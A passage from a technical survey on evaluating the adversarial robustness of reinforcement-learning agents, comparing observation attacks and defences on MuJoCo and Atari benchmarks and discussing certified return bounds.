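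One published result could conceal this pattern. Under RS on Walker2d, a victim trained with RaC-Radial, which adjusts the weight of the robustness term during training, has an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002. If 22 per cent of its episodes returned nearly zero and the rest returned about 4,849, both statistics would match the published values, but the mean would be only about 3,800. Other distributions would also fit, so the victim may not collapse at all. The mean and the share of episodes below some low threshold would help to settle the question.

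The ordering of certified bound, worst-case return and attacked return also holds for expected returns. The mean estimates expected return, but the interquartile mean does not. A tester who wants a separate figure for bad episodes can use the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 5 or 10 per cent of returns. In the example with 5,000 and 0, the worst 10 per cent of episodes average 0. Detecting rare failures also takes many episodes. If an attack makes the victim fall once in 100 episodes, there is a 60 per cent chance that a test of 50 episodes will include no falls.

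### Which trained agent to attack

Training twice with the same method but different random seeds can produce policies of very different robustness. A tester judging a training method therefore needs a rule for choosing which policy to attack.

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and attacked them all with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS. They ranked the agents by their lowest return under any of these attacks and attacked only the median agent with SA-RL. The result describes what a developer can expect from a typical training run. But the median agent under RS may not be the median under SA-RL, because resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to the other.

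In 2021, training SA-RL adversaries for every agent may have taken too much computation. At the 2026 speed of about 28 CPU-minutes per adversary, training 150 adversaries for each of 21 agents would take about 1,440 CPU-hours, roughly as much as one of the full sweeps above. The tester could then rank the agents by how well they perform against SA-RL, the attack that matters for this comparison.

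Andam and colleagues began with agents that had a high natural return, tested them against 40 RS attackers and dropped those that did badly. They ran the full evaluation on the rest and reported the agent that did best under attack. This shows what a method can achieve when a developer trains many agents and can identify the best one.

Scores for the median agent are not comparable with scores for the best agent. Suppose a method produces agents whose worst-case returns average 2,000, with a standard deviation of 600. The median of 21 agents will be close to 2,000, while the best of 21 will be around 3,100. Two papers could therefore report scores about 1,100 points apart for the same method, even if both used perfect attacks.

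Choosing the best agent also tends to overstate robustness. The chosen agent may really be robust, or the attackers trained against it may have been unusually weak. Running new episodes doesn't correct this bias, because it only measures the same attackers more precisely. The tester has to train new attackers with new seeds against the chosen agent. This problem doesn't arise when the claim is about one particular policy, such as one a company is about to deploy, because the tester attacks that policy regardless of what the training method usually produces.

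### Signs of a weak attack

An adversary can always report the true state, so an optimal adversary never leaves the victim with more than its natural return. An attack that raises the return is worse than no attack. On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues measured a natural return of 4,487 for an SA-PPO victim and 4,875 under the critic attack. The difference is about 40 standard errors, too large to be chance. The altered readings must have made the robot walk better, perhaps by pushing it into a faster gait. On Ant, three of the six attacks left the SA-PPO victim above its natural return. The SA-RL adversaries in the same paper brought both victims well below their natural returns, so both were vulnerable to a stronger attack.

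A gradient attack is also suspect if it does less damage than random noise with the same budget. Random noise reduced the SA-PPO victim's reward on Hopper from 3,705 to 2,710, while the critic attack left it at 3,789. Evidently, either the gradients pointed the wrong way or the critic poorly predicted which perturbations would hurt the victim.

A ten-step attack that does less damage than a one-step attack is also suspicious. Mohan and colleagues found this with a DQN victim on LunarLander. Averaged over several budgets, one-step FGSM left 79 per cent of the clean performance and ten-step PGD left 85 per cent. They conclude that one gradient step is enough to change the victim's decisions. Both attacks try to raise a loss, and the tester can learn more by comparing the loss each one reaches. If PGD reaches a lower loss than FGSM, its search is faulty, for example because its steps are too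 small. If PGD reaches a higher loss but does less harm, the search works but the loss is the wrong target, since changing the victim's preferred action doesn't always lower its return.

The return should fall or stay level as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. A tester can check this by running the same attack at several budgets. At ε = 0, the attacked return should equal the natural return. At a very large ε, the adversary can report almost anything, and most victims should fail completely. If the return stays high even then, the attack is probably broken. An adversary trained at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the tester should test it there too.

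Sometimes the perturbation never reaches the victim. For a PPO victim in a highway driving task, Mohan and colleagues report a score of exactly 1.000, or no change from clean performance, under every attack and with every defence. One of those defences cut another agent's score on a version of the same task to about 0.15. The unchanged score doesn't show robustness, because a policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce it, as would a program that ignores the altered readings. For one victim on Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues report a return of 4,058 with a standard deviation of 1,410, both without an attack and under the critic attack. Another victim's natural and attacked figures also match on Ant. Either the attack output the true state throughout, or somebody copied the natural results into the wrong column. Logging the average size of the perturbation would reveal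 the first problem.

A learned adversary may need more training. The tester should plot the victim's return over the adversary's training and continue if the curve is still falling at the end. Training the few best adversaries for twice as long is also a good check. If the best adversary used the highest learning rate in the grid, an even higher one might work better. To check whether the search was large enough, the tester can take a random half of the attackers and find the lowest return among them. If it is much higher than the lowest return in the full set, doubling the number of attackers again might well uncover a stronger one.

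Finally, the tester should run every attack on an undefended victim. Published attacks bring an ordinary PPO policy's score on Ant from 5,687 to below zero. A test program that leaves such a policy at 4,000 has a fault, and its results for a defended policy mean little. SA-RL fails this check on Atari, so a good score under SA-RL is no evidence that an Atari defence works. The undefended victim must also be competent. The PPO agent that Mohan and colleagues trained on LunarLander scored 28 to 47 per cent higher under attack than without it. They warn against reading this as robustness, since the agent had hardly learned the task and had little performance to lose.

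### What the RoAd-RL library covers

RoAd-RL automates much of the routine work. It connects to Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of training algorithms, and to Gymnasium, a standard set of environments. It runs attacks over a range of budgets and random seeds, stores the results in a common format, and calculates the conditional value at risk and the return in the worst few per cent of episodes. Mohan and colleagues used it to run 115,200 episodes, covering 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence.

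The library's three gradient attacks are FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few coordinates that most affect the decision. It has no RS, SA-RL or PA-AD, and its developers list black-box attacks, adversarial training and certified robustness as future work. A tester who used only the built-in attacks would therefore stop at the second step of the procedure. However, the library defines an attack as a function that receives the observation and the policy and returns an altered observation, so a tester could train an SA-RL or PA-AD adversary elsewhere and plug it in for the final measurement. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues have released the code for their attacks.

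The library's main summary score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area for clean performance. It can hide failure at a particular budget. A victim that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and then declines linearly to zero at 0.05 would still score about 0.75. A claim about one particular budget therefore needs the return at that budget.

The built-in defences process the observation after the attack has altered it. According to Mohan and colleagues, the attack receives the policy but not the defence, so it computes its gradients without accounting for the defence. Averaging the last three observations raised one LunarLander agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, but an attack that accounted for the averaging might have undone the gain. SA-RL would account for it automatically if the tester trained the adversary against the policy and the averaging filter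 together. Since the filter gives the victim a memory, the adversary would need one too.

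## How published defences fared as attacks grew stronger

SA-PPO protects a policy fairly well against MAD and Robust Sarsa (RS) on three of the four standard MuJoCo tasks, but it protects poorly against stronger attacks on two of those three. SA-PPO counts as certified training in these tests because its smoothness penalty uses convex relaxation. Zhang and colleagues attacked SA-PPO policies with random noise, gradient attacks and SA-RL in 2021, and Sun and colleagues then added PA-AD at the same budgets. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

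| Task | Natural | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Loss under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 77% |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 77% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 | 31% |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 130% |

The loss is the fall in return as a share of the natural return, so it exceeds 100 per cent when the return under attack is negative. On Ant, the loss is 21 per cent under RS, 41 per cent under SA-RL and 130 per cent under PA-AD. On Walker2d, it is at most 18 per cent under MAD and RS, 35 per cent under SA-RL and 77 per cent under PA-AD. On Hopper, by contrast, RS alone causes a loss of about 70 per cent, and the learned adversaries add little to it.

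The PA-AD column probably describes the same policies as the other columns, which match the 2021 figures down to the standard deviations. But Sun and colleagues also describe training robust agents themselves, for 5 million steps on most tasks and 10 million on Ant. If they attacked these newly trained policies with PA-AD, part of the difference between the last two return columns comes from the policies and not the attacks. A gap of 3,807 points on Ant would still be hard to explain that way.

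### Compared with no defence at all

The penalty may still help a policy that loses much of its reward, since an undefended policy may lose even more. On Walker2d, an ordinary PPO policy scores 1,336 points under RS and SA-PPO scores 3,808. Under PA-AD, they score 804 and 1,042. On this task, only a small part of SA-PPO's advantage under RS carries over to the stronger attack.

On Ant, both policies have negative returns under the PA-AD attack, −2,580 without the defence and −1,296 with it. The higher return is no use to a developer who needs the robot to walk forwards.

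The clearest success is on HalfCheetah. SA-RL, the strongest attack on ordinary PPO, reduces its return to −660, while SA-PPO's return never falls below 2,512. Without an attack, however, SA-PPO's return is 3,632, about half of ordinary PPO's 7,117.

### Policies that train against an adversary

The results of attack-driven defences depend heavily on how strong the training adversary is. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against the critic attack, as Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed, and then tested them with all six of their attacks. Training against this weak attack left the policies easier to attack than an ordinary PPO policy with no defence. Their lowest return was 291 on Hopper, compared with 636 for the PPO policy, and 733 on Walker2d, compared with 1,086.

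ATLA uses an SA-RL adversary instead. On Ant, the lowest return under Zhang and colleagues' attacks was 33 for ATLA alone, 716 with a memory added, and 3,765 with both a memory and SA-PPO's smoothness penalty. Without the memory and the penalty, ATLA was no better than SA-PPO. Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage for ATLA alone on Hopper and Walker2d, but their table shows SA-PPO ahead on both, by 1,076 to 976 and by 2,908 to 2,213.

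Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to attack both the full ATLA variant, with memory and penalty, and their own PA-ATLA. The last column gives the loss under whichever attack was strongest.

| Task | Defence | Natural | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 63% |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 | 56% |
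| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 68% |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 | 46% |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 | 39% |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 | 96% |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 | 45% |

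ATLA's results on Ant followed the same pattern as SA-PPO's. It scored 3,765 points under SA-RL, the best result of 2021 on that task, but only 220 under PA-AD. The policy had learned to withstand one kind of learned adversary but failed against another with the same budget.

Percentage losses are useful for comparing attacks on a single policy, but they can mislead when comparing policies whose natural returns differ, so that comparison needs the returns themselves. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD reduces ATLA's return by 58 per cent and SA-PPO's by only 31 per cent, yet ATLA ends at 2,576 and SA-PPO at 2,512, a difference well within sampling error. ATLA's return is 2,500 points higher when there is no attack, so a developer would choose ATLA.

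PA-ATLA has the highest minimum on all four tasks, but its lead is less secure than it looks. It trained against the attack that lowers its rivals' returns the most. Sun and colleagues also report that their SA-RL adversaries used the settings that had worked best for ordinary PPO, whereas the SA-RL figures for ATLA match those from the wider 2021 search. A search aimed at PA-ATLA itself might have found lower returns.

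The strength of both defences also depends heavily on the length of training. When Sun and colleagues cut the training steps by half or more, ATLA's minimum fell from 1,232 to 477 on Hopper and from 2,576 to 856 on HalfCheetah. PA-ATLA's minimum on HalfCheetah fell from 3,840 to 1,670, though PA-ATLA stayed ahead of ATLA on every task. A paper that trained either method briefly would therefore report a much weaker defence under the same name.

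### Averages that hide the worst attack

Sun and colleagues rank defences by their average return across five attacks, including random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO ranks above ATLA because its average is higher (3,259 against 3,178), although its minimum is lower (1,042 against 1,224). On Ant, SA-PPO averages 2,855 even though one attack makes its return negative.

Averaging a policy's scores across attacks is misleading because an attacker will use the attack that works. Adding weak attacks also raises a fragile policy's average without making the policy harder to defeat. Suppose a policy keeps 4,000 points under each of four weak attacks and 0 under a strong one, for an average of 3,200. Adding five more weak attacks, under which it also keeps 4,000 points, raises the average to 3,600, while the minimum stays at 0.

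### Defended Atari agents

Defences have held up better on Atari, at least within the budget used in training. Sun and colleagues attacked the original released SA-DQN and RADIAL agents. RADIAL-A3C applies the RADIAL loss to A3C, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to A2C. Every attack used 30 PGD steps per decision, and each figure is an average over 50 episodes. The gradient-attack column gives the lowest score across four attacks on single decisions.

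| Victim | Game | ε | Natural | Gradient attacks | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN | BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,233 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 40,572 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 988 | 999 |
| RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 460 | 397 |
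| RADIAL-A3C | RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C | BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 644 | 620 |

At an attack budget of 1/255, PA-AD lowers the score by at most 17 per cent, and in BankHeist it does no better than the gradient attacks. This budget is several times larger than the one that reduced undefended DQN agents to the lowest possible score in RoadRunner. The comparison isn't exact, because the defended agents play a simplified version of the games. They see one frame at a time instead of four, and SA-DQN chooses among at most six actions instead of 18. Both changes give an adversary less to exploit.

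Sun and colleagues suggest that discrete actions also help the defender. A small perturbation has no effect unless it changes the agent's action, whereas on MuJoCo even a tiny shift in the observation slightly changes the motor commands.

At a budget of 3/255, PA-AD cuts RADIAL-DQN's RoadRunner score by 97 per cent. The agent was trained for 1/255, but the RADIAL paper also reported its scores at 3/255 as evidence of robustness, so this is a fair test of that claim. The RADIAL paper's own PGD attack left a score of 39,560 at 3/255, while the equivalent attack by Sun and colleagues left 9,808 and PA-AD left 1,366. The two papers may have tested different agents, because the scores without an attack also differ, at 44,495 in the RADIAL tests and 39,102 in the later ones. RADIAL-A3C scores lower without an attack but keeps more than 96 per cent of its RoadRunner score at 3/255.

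Sun and colleagues also trained defences on BankHeist with the ordinary four-frame observation and the full set of actions. An undefended A2C agent's score fell from 1,228 to 284 under PA-AD at 3/255. Under the same attack, an agent trained against FGSM scored 521, one trained with the SA smoothness penalty scored 644, and one trained with PA-ATLA scored 757. At 1/255, PA-ATLA's lead over the smoothness penalty was only 26 points, which chance could explain. PA-AD was the strongest attack on all these agents at both budgets.

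### RADIAL's first tests on robots

RADIAL's developers tested their PPO policies on MuJoCo with MAD at a budget of 0.075. MAD reduced the return from 3,738 to 3,252 on Hopper, from 5,252 to 4,475 on Walker2d and from 4,724 to 4,480 on HalfCheetah. The largest loss, on Walker2d, was 15 per cent.

They also tried a "compounding" attack, which first learns a model that predicts the environment's next state. At each decision it uses the model to simulate the victim's next three steps, then searches for the perturbation that pushes the simulated robot farthest from where it would otherwise be. The results were similar to MAD's, with returns of 3,439, 4,350 and 4,383 on the same three tasks. The attack doesn't take reward into account, and a robot that ends up in an unexpected place may still be running well. The developers themselves proposed an objective aimed at making the agent fail.

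Neither test used an adversary that learns from the victim's reward, and the HalfCheetah test used only half the usual budget of 0.15. The small losses were therefore weak evidence of RADIAL's worst-case return. Later results on Hopper and Walker2d were far lower.

### The 2026 retest

Andam and colleagues retrained SA, RADIAL and WocaR-RL on three MuJoCo tasks, along with combinations of these methods and three new ones called RaC. They then attacked each policy with the 2,328 RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attackers from their search. Each row of the table gives the natural return and the lowest return under any attacker for the most robust agent found with that method. Both returns are interquartile means over 1,000 episodes.

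| Method | HalfCheetah: natural | HalfCheetah: lowest | Hopper: natural | Hopper: lowest | Walker2d: natural | Walker2d: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| WocaR-RL, bare | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 3,147 | 1,151 | 4,800 | 4,444 |
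| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 2,782 | 1,157 | 4,434 | 1,603 |

On Walker2d, SA loses 93 per cent of its return, RADIAL 83 per cent and bare WocaR-RL 97 per cent. All three use provable output bounds in training, but none gives useful protection on this task by itself.

The interquartile mean of 401 may exaggerate the damage to SA on Walker2d under the strongest attack. Episode returns had a standard deviation of 2,097, which is far too large if nearly every episode ended near 401. If the attack had failed completely in 16 per cent of episodes and reduced the return to 401 in the rest, the interquartile mean and the standard deviation would both roughly match the reported figures, but the ordinary mean would be around 1,300, which is still a loss of almost 80 per cent.

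Other defences held, including RADIAL on HalfCheetah, which lost 26 points out of 4,054. Its scores under RS, SA-RL and PA-AD were within ten points of one another. The attacks evidently worked on this task, because the same search pushed bare WocaR-RL below zero, so a broken test is an unlikely explanation. Useless gradients can't be the whole explanation either, since SA-RL doesn't need them. The policy may depend little on the exact values of its readings. It is also slow, earning 4,054 points without an attack compared with about 7,100 for an ordinary PPO policy.

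WocaR-RL with the SA penalty also held up well, losing 7 per cent on Walker2d and 8 per cent on HalfCheetah. An evaluation of this size is a serious attempt to break a policy, so these two results show that collapse under learned adversaries isn't inevitable.

### What the smoothness penalty adds

The results for the bare WocaR-RL policies shouldn't count as a refutation of the method Liang and colleagues published. In the retest, WocaR-RL's robustness loss only encourages actions with a high worst-case value. The published method also has a smoothness term, which penalises changes in the policy most heavily in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. The bare version is therefore an ablation, with the smoothness term removed. "WocaR-RL + SA" is closer to the original, but it penalises changes equally in all states. Liang and colleagues had already included SA-RL and PA-AD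 in their own tests.

Adding the SA penalty raised the returns of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL under every attack on every task. On Walker2d, the return under attack was 401 with SA alone, 543 with RADIAL alone and 3,977 with both. The gains were much smaller on Hopper, at 195 points for RADIAL and 555 for WocaR-RL.

Andam and colleagues explain the benefit with a new bound on the gap between natural and worst-case return. Let π be the policy and π^wc the policy it turns into under an optimal adversary. For RADIAL the bound is

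J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ −1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)] + α · E[D_TV(π, π^wc)]

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s. The first expectation is over the actions the attacked policy takes. The distance D_TV is half the sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and α is a constant that depends on the size of the advantages. Minimising RADIAL's loss reduces the first term but does not limit the second, which the SA penalty reduces. A similar bound for WocaR-RL contains the same distance term.

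The bound could plausibly explain the jump from 543 to 3,977, but that hasn't been proven. Each figure comes from a single selected agent, and Andam and colleagues trained policies with only three random seeds. Part of the difference may be due to a lucky run or better-suited settings.

### Robustness as a constraint

A developer who adds a robustness term to the training loss has to decide how much weight λ to give it. The RaC methods ("robustness as a constraint") adjust λ during training. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial aim to keep the loss under attack below a chosen share η of the current return. For a policy that earns 5,000, a tolerance of η = 20 per cent permits a loss of Δ = 1,000. Training estimates an upper bound C on the actual loss and updates the weight by

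λ ← max(0, λ + ν · (C − Δ))

where ν is a learning rate. The weight rises while the estimated loss is above the tolerance and falls once it is below. RaC-Mono uses a different constraint, which asks that the worst-case return should not decrease from one policy update to the next.

RaC agents had the highest minimum on all three tasks, but most lost more than the tolerance allowed. Andam and colleagues tried tolerances of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and readers can use the RS results to identify which one was used for each agent in the main table.

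| Agent | Task | Tolerated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA | HalfCheetah | 50% | 4% |
| RaC-SA | Hopper | 20% | 53% |
| RaC-SA | Walker2d | 10% | 33% |
| RaC-Radial | HalfCheetah | 20% | 37% |
| RaC-Radial | Hopper | 20% | 43% |
| RaC-Radial | Walker2d | 10% | 17% |

The tolerance is a training target, not a certificate. The theoretical bound requires the largest reward or advantage over all states and actions, but the implementation uses the largest one in recent episodes. It also drops the terms that account for the policy's change during an update, and Andam and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to violations. The measured losses are undiscounted interquartile means, so they don't exactly match the quantity in the constraint, but a loss of 53 per cent against a target of 20 is too large for this mismatch to be the main reason.

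A stricter tolerance doesn't reliably produce a more robust policy. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, RaC-Radial kept 888 points under RS on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,680 at 20 per cent and 3,769 at 50 per cent. RaC replaces the choice of λ with the choice of η, which is easier to interpret, but η still needs tuning.

### No attack dominates

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, PA-AD was the strongest attack on 11 of 12 defended MuJoCo policies, often by more than 1,000 points. In the retest, however, RS was the strongest attack most often and PA-AD least often.

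In 11 of the 24 cases, the strongest attack beat the next by fewer than 50 points, so those wins mean little. A better comparison is how far a tester would have overstated each policy's minimum return by using only one of the attacks. The table gives this error in points of return, calculated from the published results.

| Attack used alone | Policies on which it was strongest | Average overstatement | Largest overstatement |
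|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 13 | 195 | 1,064 |
| SA-RL | 8 | 119 | 1,505 |
| PA-AD | 3 | 126 | 782 |

RS produces the lowest score most often of the three attacks, but it has the largest average error because it usually beats the others narrowly and sometimes falls far short of them. On Walker2d, RS reduced RaC-SA's score only to 4,858 points, while SA-RL reduced it to 3,866. PA-AD seldom produces the lowest score, but its largest error is the smallest of the three. Each attack used alone would have overstated at least one policy's minimum score by more than 750 points.

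The change in ranking between the two papers has several possible causes. Andam and colleagues trained many more RS attackers per policy than the earlier tests did, which gave RS a much better chance of finding good settings. They left out Ant, where PA-AD had its greatest advantage. Their implementation of PA-AD may also be weaker, but readers cannot check this because the published results include no undefended PPO policy to compare with the earlier figures.

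### The same defence in different papers

SA on the same tasks, at the same budgets, has quite different results in the two sets of tests.

| Task | Earlier tests: natural | Earlier tests: lowest | 2026 retest: natural | 2026 retest: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 856 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 1,042 | 6,129 | 401 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 2,512 | 4,903 | 3,796 |

The rows compare different trained policies. The earlier results are ordinary means for an agent of median robustness, while the retest results are interquartile means for the best agent found. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stronger attacks cut SA's worst-case return on Walker2d from 1,042 to 401, or that SA became more robust on HalfCheetah.

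The result on Walker2d may come from how Andam and colleagues chose their agents, using natural return as the first criterion. Their settings for SA included a penalty weight as low as 0.001, and a weak penalty tends to allow a faster, more fragile policy. The agent's natural return of 6,129, over 1,600 points above the earlier SA agent's, fits this explanation. A slower agent with a stronger penalty might have kept more of its return under attack but been rejected on the first criterion.

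Andam and colleagues also trained RADIAL differently from its developers. The developers trained their MuJoCo policies for 4.1 million steps and gave the ordinary and adversarial losses equal weight. Andam and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and tried robustness weights of at most 0.1 for RADIAL. If that weight multiplies RADIAL's loss directly, as their general formula suggests, their training put much less emphasis on robustness. The minimum of 543 on Walker2d is a valid upper bound on the worst-case performance of the policy they trained, but it may understate how robust RADIAL can be.

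Developers also tend to tune their own method most carefully. ATLA with the smoothness penalty was the most robust defence in the 2021 paper, PA-ATLA had the best averages in the next, and RaC had the highest minimums in the retest. Each result may be correct, but all three come from groups that had their own method in the comparison.

Results on Hopper are the most consistent across these differences. Eleven defended policies from the two sets of tests have natural returns between 2,276 and 3,705, and the strongest attack reduces these to between 596 and 1,529. The policies include every defence in the tables above, with and without provable bounds in training. The defences help, since an undefended policy has a return of only 160 under PA-AD, but all eleven defended policies still lose more than 40 per cent of their natural return.

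## Comparing attacked returns with certified bounds

PA-AD pushed SA-PPO's return on Ant below zero, even though SA-PPO was trained with sound output bounds. The return can still fall sharply when every bound is correct, because small permitted errors add up over an episode.

Suppose a proof shows that no allowed perturbation can move a car sideways by more than 1 centimetre per step. An adversary that always pushes the same way can still move the car by a metre in 100 steps. The policy may not correct the drift, because its readings are false. Once the car reaches the edge of the road, where it seldom drove in training, the network may react much more strongly to a perturbation of the same size. Liang and colleagues criticise bounds on single decisions for ignoring this shift.

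### From changed actions to lost return

A theorem does link the two levels. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2020 with an error in the constant, and Andam and colleagues give this corrected version:

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ [2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²] · E[D_TV(π, π^wc)]

The symbols π^wc and D_TV have the same meaning as in the bound for RADIAL, and max|R| is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The total variation distance D_TV is 0 when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 when they have no action in common. The average is over the states that the unattacked victim visits, with later states discounted. A tester can therefore estimate this average from episodes without an attack, even though an attack would lead the victim to other states.

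That convenience comes with a large factor in front. In the proof, the factor is the sum of two terms. The first, 2 · max|R|/(1 − γ), covers rewards lost because the victim acts differently in the states it usually visits. The second, 2γ · max|R|/(1 − γ)², covers rewards lost because it ends up in different states. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the terms are 200 and 19,800, so the second makes up 99 per cent of the total of 20,000.

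The 2020 version left out the division by 1 − γ in the first term, which gives a factor of 19,802. The error is minor here but grows as γ falls. At γ = 0.5, the old factor is 6 and the correct one is 8. The old version also used the largest distance in any state, while the new one uses the average.

With these rewards, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no adversary can lower the victim's return by more than 200. The theorem therefore tells us something new only if the average distance is below 0.01. It guarantees a drop of at most 10 only if the average distance is 0.0005 or less.

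In some environments, the loss comes close to the bound even with this factor. Suppose a victim earns 1 at every step until it makes one particular mistake, and −1 at every step afterwards. Without an attack it never makes the mistake, and its return is 100. If an adversary can cause the mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, the distance is 0.001, the bound on the loss is 20, and the actual loss is 18.2. At a probability of 0.01, the bound is 200 and the actual loss is about 100. A theorem that uses no information about the environment except its largest reward can't give a much tighter bound. Attacks do less damage in most tasks, but a tester needs to use some knowledge of the task to get a better guarantee.

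The theorem also requires a proven upper bound on the distance at each state, so the tester has to use convex relaxation rather than a gradient search such as MAD.

A distance of 0.01 is very small for a victim that draws its motor commands from a Gaussian distribution. With one motor, the adversary reaches this distance by shifting the mean command by 2.5 per cent of the standard deviation, or 0.0125 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

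The bound is looser for a deterministic victim with continuous controls. Such a victim puts all its probability on one command, so the distance is 1 wherever the command changes, however slightly. Nearly every perturbation changes the command a little, so the average distance is close to 1 and the bound on the loss is close to 20,000. The MuJoCo victims in published tests mostly act deterministically, and for them the theorem is useless as a certificate. A tester could apply the theorem to the version of the policy that samples its actions, but the result would hold only for that version.

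When a deterministic victim chooses among separate actions, the average distance is the share of decisions that the adversary changes. Oikarinen and colleagues proved that an adversary could not change 99.4 per cent of a RADIAL-DQN agent's actions on RoadRunner. If the same share held under discounting, and the rewards were scaled to between −1 and 1, the distance would be at most 0.006 and the loss at most 120 out of a possible 200.

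### Measures that cover a whole episode

Several measures, some from the work on RADIAL and WocaR-RL, apply directly to the return, without using the theorem. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) and *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) prove bounds for policies that add random noise to their own observations.

| Measure | Status | Limit on the adversary | Main conditions |
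|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute worst-case reward (RADIAL) | Proof | Per step | Deterministic policy and environment, separate actions |
| Greedy worst-case reward (RADIAL) | Estimate | Per step | Separate actions |
| Worst-attack value (WocaR-RL) | Estimate | Per step | Trained network close to the exact solution |
| Policy smoothing | Proof at 95% confidence | ℓ2, total for the episode | Noise on every reading, limited number of steps |
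| CROP, expectation and percentile | Proof at a chosen confidence | ℓ2, per step | Noise on every reading, limited number of steps, separate actions |
| CROP, absolute bound | Proof at a chosen confidence | ℓ2, per step | Decisions averaged over noise, deterministic environment, separate actions |

### Greedy worst-case reward and the WocaR-RL estimate

The absolute worst-case reward comes from RADIAL's search through every allowed action sequence, which is feasible only for very short episodes. Three possible actions at each of 80 steps already give about 10³⁸ sequences. The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) follows a single sequence instead. At each step the program does the following:

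1. It computes an interval for the value of every action.
2. It lists the actions that might come out on top, which are those whose upper end reaches the highest lower end.
3. It makes the victim take the listed action that the victim's own network values least, and moves on to the next state.

The computation grows only linearly with episode length, but the result is no longer a bound. It can be too high, because the action with the lowest value at the current step may not lead to the lowest return. In the earlier example with the trap, GWC would make the victim wait, for a return of 8, when the worst case is −19. The result can also be too low, because loose intervals put actions on the list that no allowed perturbation can cause, and GWC may choose one of them.

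Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with the full search on the opening of Freeway, where the full search was feasible. They counted how often the agent reached its first point. The two measures agreed in every episode at three of the five budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC overestimated the worst-case reward in the remaining three. This is encouraging, but a greedy search has little chance to go wrong over a short stretch with one reward.

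The worst-attack value in WocaR-RL plans ahead. It is the solution of the equation

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ · min Q(s′, a′)]

where the minimum is over the actions a′ that an adversary can induce in the next state s′. In the trap example it gives the correct worst case of −19. Liang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to this solution. If the list of inducible actions comes from output bounds, it may contain too many actions but never too few, so the exact solution is a true lower bound.

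In practice, a network learns the solution from recorded steps, with no bound on its error. Those steps may include few of the states that an attack would reach. With continuous controls, the program also has to search for the minimum by gradient descent (50 steps on MuJoCo), and if the search stops too early, the value is too high.

### Return certificates from added noise

Policy smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every reading before the policy receives it. If an adversary shifts the readings by much less than σ, the noisy readings have similar distributions with and without the attack, so the distribution of outcomes can't change much either.

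Kumar and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose the noisy policy achieves some result, such as winning a game, with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Under any allowed attack, it still achieves that result with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The budget B limits the perturbations of the whole episode taken together: their squared lengths may add up to at most B². A policy that wins 95 per cent of its games is certain to win at least 74 per cent if B = σ, and at least 36 per cent if B = 2σ.

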